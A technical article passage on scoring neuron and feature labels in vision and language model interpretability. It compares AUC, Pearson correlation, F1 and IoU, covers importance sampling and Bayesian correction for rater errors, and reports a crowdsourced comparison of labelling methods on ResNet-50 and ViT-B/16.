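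The researchers judged labels by three scores. The first two are the unit's mean activation on images generated from the label and the AUC for distinguishing those images from 500 random photographs. Both resemble the scores of Kopf and colleagues and, like them, handle overly specific labels poorly. The third is the Pearson correlation between the unit's activations on real images and SigLIP's estimate of how well the label fits each image. The table gives averages over 200 units in each of four models, using the largest list of candidate labels.

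| Method | AUC | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 0.90 | 0.257 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.88 | 0.283 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.88 | 0.251 |
| SemanticLens | 0.85 | 0.248 |

Across all methods and candidate lists, AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 and correlation from 0.23 to 0.28. The labels would seem nearly right from the AUCs alone but poor from the correlations alone. One unit can have both a high AUC and a low correlation because AUC does not depend on the proportion of images that contain the concept, while correlation falls as images without the concept increasingly outnumber those with it. For example, suppose a unit's activations follow two bell curves of equal width, one for images with the concept and one for images without it, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.90. The correlation is then 0.48 if the concept is present in 10 per cent of images,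 0.18 at 1 per cent and 0.06 at 0.1 per cent.

The low correlations show that a label with an AUC of 0.90 still leaves a lot of the unit's behaviour unexplained, at least as SigLIP interprets the label. They do not prove that the labels are bad, since errors in SigLIP's estimates also reduce the correlations.

The best-scoring method also depends on the metric. Contrastive Semantic Projection leads on AUC and Linear Explanations on correlation. Bouanani and colleagues point out that Linear Explanations fits the unit's whole range of activations, so it optimises something close to the correlation used to evaluate it. Part of its lead on correlation therefore comes from how it is fitted.

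The clearest support for contrastive images comes from a separate experiment in which vision-language models proposed labels. Showing the models weakly activating images alongside strongly activating ones significantly raised the correlation for all but one model, by over 18 per cent in the best case. Correlation was not used to choose those labels.

### One label for many features

McCann also measured how precisely a label identifies its feature among the 722 human-labelled features described earlier. Picking out one feature takes 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplies 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" came from 18 layers and four kinds of component.

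Annotators had recorded some of the detail missing from the labels. They added notes to 70 features, and 39 of these notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Publishing only the label leaves these qualifications out.

High IoU scores limit how different two units with the same label can be. If a label has an IoU of $u$ with one unit and $v$ with another on the same inputs, the IoU between the two units' activity is at least $u+v-1$, because $1-IoU$ obeys the triangle inequality. If both scores are 0.9, the units' IoU is at least 0.8, so they are near duplicates and can reasonably share a label. If both scores are 0.5, the units may have no active inputs in common. For example, two units labeled "plural nouns" could each respond to a different half of all plural nouns.

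McCann proposes dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share it, which takes little computation and would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101. This correction seems too crude, because it penalises correct labels on duplicate features and can be avoided by rewording a label. The same dataset has separate groups called "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases). Comparing each feature with similar ones avoids both problems, but with eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, it takes about 32 times as much computation as ordinary detection scoring.

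*CLIP-Dissect* already includes a mild version of this idea. It penalizes a label according to how well the label fits the top images of other neurons in the same layer, so it is less likely to choose a label that suits many neurons.

### A checklist for reading a label's score

1. Find out which metric judged the label and which one chose it. If they are the same, look for a score on new inputs.
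2. Check whether the paper treats the unit or the concept as the truth, since this swaps precision with recall and AUC with inverse AUC.
3. If the score comes from ratings of top inputs, or from a mix of top and random inputs, look for inputs that fit the label but leave the unit inactive.
4. If the score is an inverse AUC or an activation difference, look for inputs that activate the unit but don't fit the label.
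5. If the metric passes both tests, check that the inputs are representative. Convert precision to the unit's real activation frequency if they are not.
6. Look at the score itself, not just the ranking, and compare it with the score of a shuffled label or an untrained network.
7. Before treating the label as a name for one unit, count how many other units share it.

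## Scoring labels at a reasonable cost with a metric that passes

Recall remains popular largely because it is cheap to measure, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. For a unit that is active on 100 of 50,000 images, recall depends only on those 100, so raters can ignore the rest. Pearson correlation, F1 and IoU also depend on how many of the 49,900 inactive images fit the label, so raters have to look at those too.

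*Beyond Top Activations*, a crowdsourced study by the same three researchers and Akshay Kulkarni, reports the cost of human ratings. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a task with 15 images costs 6 cents, or 0.4 cents per judgement. With three raters per image, measuring recall for this unit costs $1.20, while rating all 50,000 images for one label on one unit costs $600. Ratings from a large language model also cost money, so automated scores tend to rest on small samples too.

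### Choosing the metric and the data

For graded activations, Pearson correlation is the best default. It passes both label tests by a wide margin and needs no binarisation threshold. It also takes moderate activations into account. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that these matter, because a neuron's effect on the network's output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs rather than concentrated in those that activate it most. Cosine similarity also passes, but a high resting activation can distort its scores.

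F1 and IoU are suitable if the unit is binary or the label is only meant to describe when the unit is on, and they rank labels identically. The threshold then needs to appear beside the score, preferably with the result for a second threshold, because a very strict threshold can make both metrics insensitive to missing labels.

Any combined score should come with its recall and precision. A label with an F1 of 0.45 can have a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3, or the reverse. The first label is too generic and the second too specific, so they need opposite corrections.

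Finally, researchers should score the label on inputs that were not used to write it, especially if the method picked the highest-scoring label from a long list of candidates.

### Sampling unevenly and correcting for it

Rating only a random sample of images saves money but works badly for rare concepts. If a concept is present in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images has an 84 per cent chance of containing none. Researchers therefore pick more of the images that are likely to affect the score. This doesn't bias the score if they weight each rating by the inverse of its image's chance of selection, a method called importance sampling.

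Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 images, and those 100 all show dogs. Its label is "animal", which fits all 100 active images and 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Raters see 50 active images and 50 inactive ones, much as in top-and-random sampling. In a typical sample, the label fits all 50 active images and 5 of the inactive ones.

Each active image had a 50/100 chance of being selected, so it counts as 2 images. Each inactive image had a 50/9,900 chance, so it counts as 198. The 5 inactive animal images therefore count as 990 false positives.

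| Score for "animal" | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 0.29 |

The correct label, "dog", scores 1 throughout. Without the correction, "animal" scores almost as high, though the raters gave the same answers in both columns.

Large weights also magnify mistakes. If one rater mistakes a wolf in an inactive image for a dog, that image counts as 198 false positives, and the correlation for "dog" drops from 1 to 0.57. Weighting can't help with images outside the sample, so a label that is too generic still gets a perfect corrected score if it fits none of the sampled inactive images.

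*Beyond Top Activations* reduces both problems with model-guided importance sampling, which uses a cheap model to guess where the concept appears.

1. Run the network on all $n$ images. This gives every activation exactly and needs no raters.
2. Have SigLIP, the image-text model used in the known-concept test, estimate how well the label fits each image.
3. Standardise both lists to get $\bar a_i$ and $\hat c_i$, which measure how far each value lies from its average. Then give image $i$ the selection probability

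$$q_i = 0.8\,\frac{|\bar a_i\,\hat c_i|}{\sum_j |\bar a_j\,\hat c_j|} + \frac{0.2}{n}.$$

4. Draw images with these probabilities and show them to raters.
5. Weight each rating by $1/(n q_i)$ and compute the correlation from the weighted ratings.

The product $\bar a_i \hat c_i$ is SigLIP's estimate of the image's contribution to the correlation. Sampling images in proportion to the size of their true contributions minimizes the variance of the correlation estimate. If all contributions also had the same sign, the weights would exactly cancel the differences between images, and any sample would give the correct correlation.

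The second term gives every image some chance of being selected, no matter how wrong SigLIP is about it. It also caps each rating's weight at five times what it would be in a random sample.

If SigLIP recognised animals perfectly in the example above, 180 draws would include about 120 active images, 15 inactive animals and 45 other images. A random sample of the same size would include about 2 active images, 18 inactive animals and 160 other images. Guided sampling therefore finds far more active images and nearly as many inactive animals, which show that the label is too generic.

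In the researchers' tests, guided sampling needed about one-thirteenth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy. The gain depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. The researchers simulated samples of 180 images for the 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 layer. For about half of the neurons, SigLIP detected the concept almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99, and guided sampling reduced the average relative error in the correlation from 68 to 9 per cent. For the 217 neurons where SigLIP's AUC was below 0.6, the error was 27 per cent with either sampling method.

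Where no such model exists, as may happen with specialised scientific images, the activations alone can guide the sampling. The best version the researchers tried selected images with probability mostly proportional to $\bar a_i^2$. It clearly beat random sampling, but not the version guided by SigLIP.

### Allowing for raters' mistakes

Mechanical Turk raters gave the wrong answer about 23 per cent of the time. At that error rate, even a perfect explanation can score near zero if the concept is rare. Suppose a unit responds to exactly the 50 images, out of 50,000, that contain a concept, and one rater judges each image. The rater would miss about 12 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 11,500 others, and the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.04. A majority vote of three raters would raise it only to 0.07.

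The researchers instead estimate the probability that the concept is present, given the votes. If $k$ of $m$ raters say yes, each rater errs with probability $\eta$, and the probability before any votes is $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives

$$c_i = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}.$$

They use two versions of the prior $\pi$. The uniform prior is 0.05 for every image. The SigLIP prior is SigLIP's estimate for each image, so it can be high or close to zero. The table shows the formula's results for three raters with $\eta = 0.23$.

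| Raters who say yes | Majority vote | Prior of 0.05 | Prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

Under majority voting, a concept is marked present if two of three raters vote for it. With a prior of 0.05, the concept is still probably absent after two such votes, because two raters carelessly vote for an absent concept more often than a concept that rare appears.

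The formula assumes that raters err independently and equally often on every image. Neither assumption is quite true, because an ambiguous image can mislead all three raters. The researchers also tried letting the error rate vary between images, but that model did slightly worse than the simple one, even with nine raters per image.

### The crowdsourced comparison

To check the whole procedure, the researchers had nine raters judge 600 images for each of 10 ResNet-50 neurons and compared the results with ImageNet's labels. Guided sampling and Bayesian voting together cut the number of judgements needed by a factor of about 40. The researchers therefore chose 180 images and three raters per label, which costs $2.16. They expected the correlation to have a relative error of about 20 per cent using the SigLIP prior and 25 per cent using the uniform prior.

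The main study covered 100 neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B/16. Five methods labelled each neuron, and scoring the resulting 1,000 labels cost $2,160. Random sampling with majority voting would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy.

An automated round, which used SigLIP instead of the raters, had already eliminated Network Dissection and MILAN. Of the five remaining methods, MAIA and DnD use large language models to write labels, while CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Linear Explanations choose them from a list. Linear Explanations, by Oikarinen and Weng, normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it had to use just one. The table gives the average correlations.

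| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, uniform prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranks first in every column. Its lead over every other method is statistically significant with the SigLIP prior, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not significant with the uniform prior (p = 0.06 on ResNet-50 and 0.43 on ViT-B/16). The ranking of the other methods varies between columns and means little.

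The researchers give two reasons for the weak results of MAIA and DnD. Both methods focus on the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific, and the quality of their labels varies a lot. MAIA sometimes produced the best label for a neuron and sometimes only "Undetermined Selectivity". MAIA ran on GPT-4o and DnD on Llama 3.1, both from 2024, so the result is little evidence of what current models could do.

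All the averages are low, partly because one concept rarely covers everything a neuron does. For example, one ResNet-50 neuron was active on both trains and invertebrates. In the automated scoring, letting Linear Explanations use an average of between four and five concepts raised its correlation on ResNet-50 from 0.24 to 0.38. Some ViT-B/16 neurons scored above 0.5 with a single concept, including one that seems to respond only to mountain goats.

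Rating errors also lower the scores, and they may have been worse in the main study than in the check. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.40 in the check but 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16 in the main study. Clear ImageNet classes are easier to judge than automatic labels, some of which are vague or meaningless. The expected error of 20 per cent is therefore probably too low. When three of the researchers rated images, their kappa was 0.77, so better raters could improve the data considerably.

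SigLIP without human ratings had an error only about 15 per cent higher than the human study's. The researchers recommend SigLIP alone for budgets below 100 judgements per label, or about 40 cents. They recommend human ratings with the SigLIP prior between 100 and 1,000 judgements, and human ratings with the uniform prior above 1,000. These thresholds come from ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well, so human ratings should become worthwhile at much smaller budgets for concepts it recognises poorly.

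### Does correlation favour methods built for it?

Linear Explanations is the only one of the five methods that fits a neuron's whole range of activations, which makes it well suited to scoring by correlation. The researchers give this as the likely reason for its success. Whether this advantage is unfair depends on what a label is for. If a label should predict activations across all inputs, a method that aims to do this deserves to win, but its win is not evidence that correlation was the right metric.

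SigLIP is a more serious source of bias. The version of Linear Explanations in the study uses a SigLIP model to find its labels, and the SigLIP prior pulls the ratings towards the outputs of a closely related model. On ViT-B/16, Linear Explanations leads CLIP-Dissect by 56 per cent with the SigLIP prior and by 9 per cent with the uniform prior. Noisier ratings under the uniform prior could also shrink the lead, so bias may not explain the whole difference. The uniform prior still gives the fairer comparison, and with it first place on ViT-B/16 is undecided.

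The human study also broke the rule about separate data, since most methods generated their labels from the same ImageNet validation images that the raters judged. With 50,000 images and one concept per label, this probably helps a method that searches for the highest correlation only slightly, but it could matter for a lead as narrow as 0.102 to 0.093.

In another experiment, the researchers took classes from other datasets, picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose label sounded most relevant to each, and measured how well that neuron detected the class. This experiment does not use correlation.

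| Target classes | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

The scores are AUCs. Linear Explanations leads again, though only barely on Places365, so its labels are useful for something other than a high correlation. The weighted ratings already collected allow another check at no extra cost, because they can also estimate true positives, false positives and false negatives, and therefore F1 at any threshold. If Linear Explanations also led on F1, its first place would depend less on the choice of metric.

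### Combining two metrics that fail

The harmonic mean of two metrics with opposite weaknesses, such as balanced accuracy and its inverse, usually passes both label tests. Oikarinen and colleagues found that combining AUC with inverse AUC also passes both, but combining recall with AUC still fails the extra labels test. The combinations had mixed results in the known-concept test, so they offer no clear advantage over Pearson correlation.

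Combining AUC with inverse AUC doesn't save any ratings either, because both need concept labels for the whole dataset. But recall needs ratings only for active inputs, and precision needs only inputs that contain the concept, which an image generator can supply. Suppose three raters judge 50 images that activate the unit and find the concept in 45, and 20 of 50 generated images activate the unit. Recall is then 0.9, precision is 0.4 and F1 is 0.55. The ratings cost 60 cents, and generating the images costs extra.

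The weak point is that the generated images may not resemble real ones. Suppose a unit labeled "animal" responds to all dogs and nothing else. If a tenth of the animals in the real dataset are dogs, precision is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18. If half the images generated for "animal" showed dogs, precision would rise to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. Prompts that name many kinds of animal, in proportion to how often each appears in the real data, would reduce this error.
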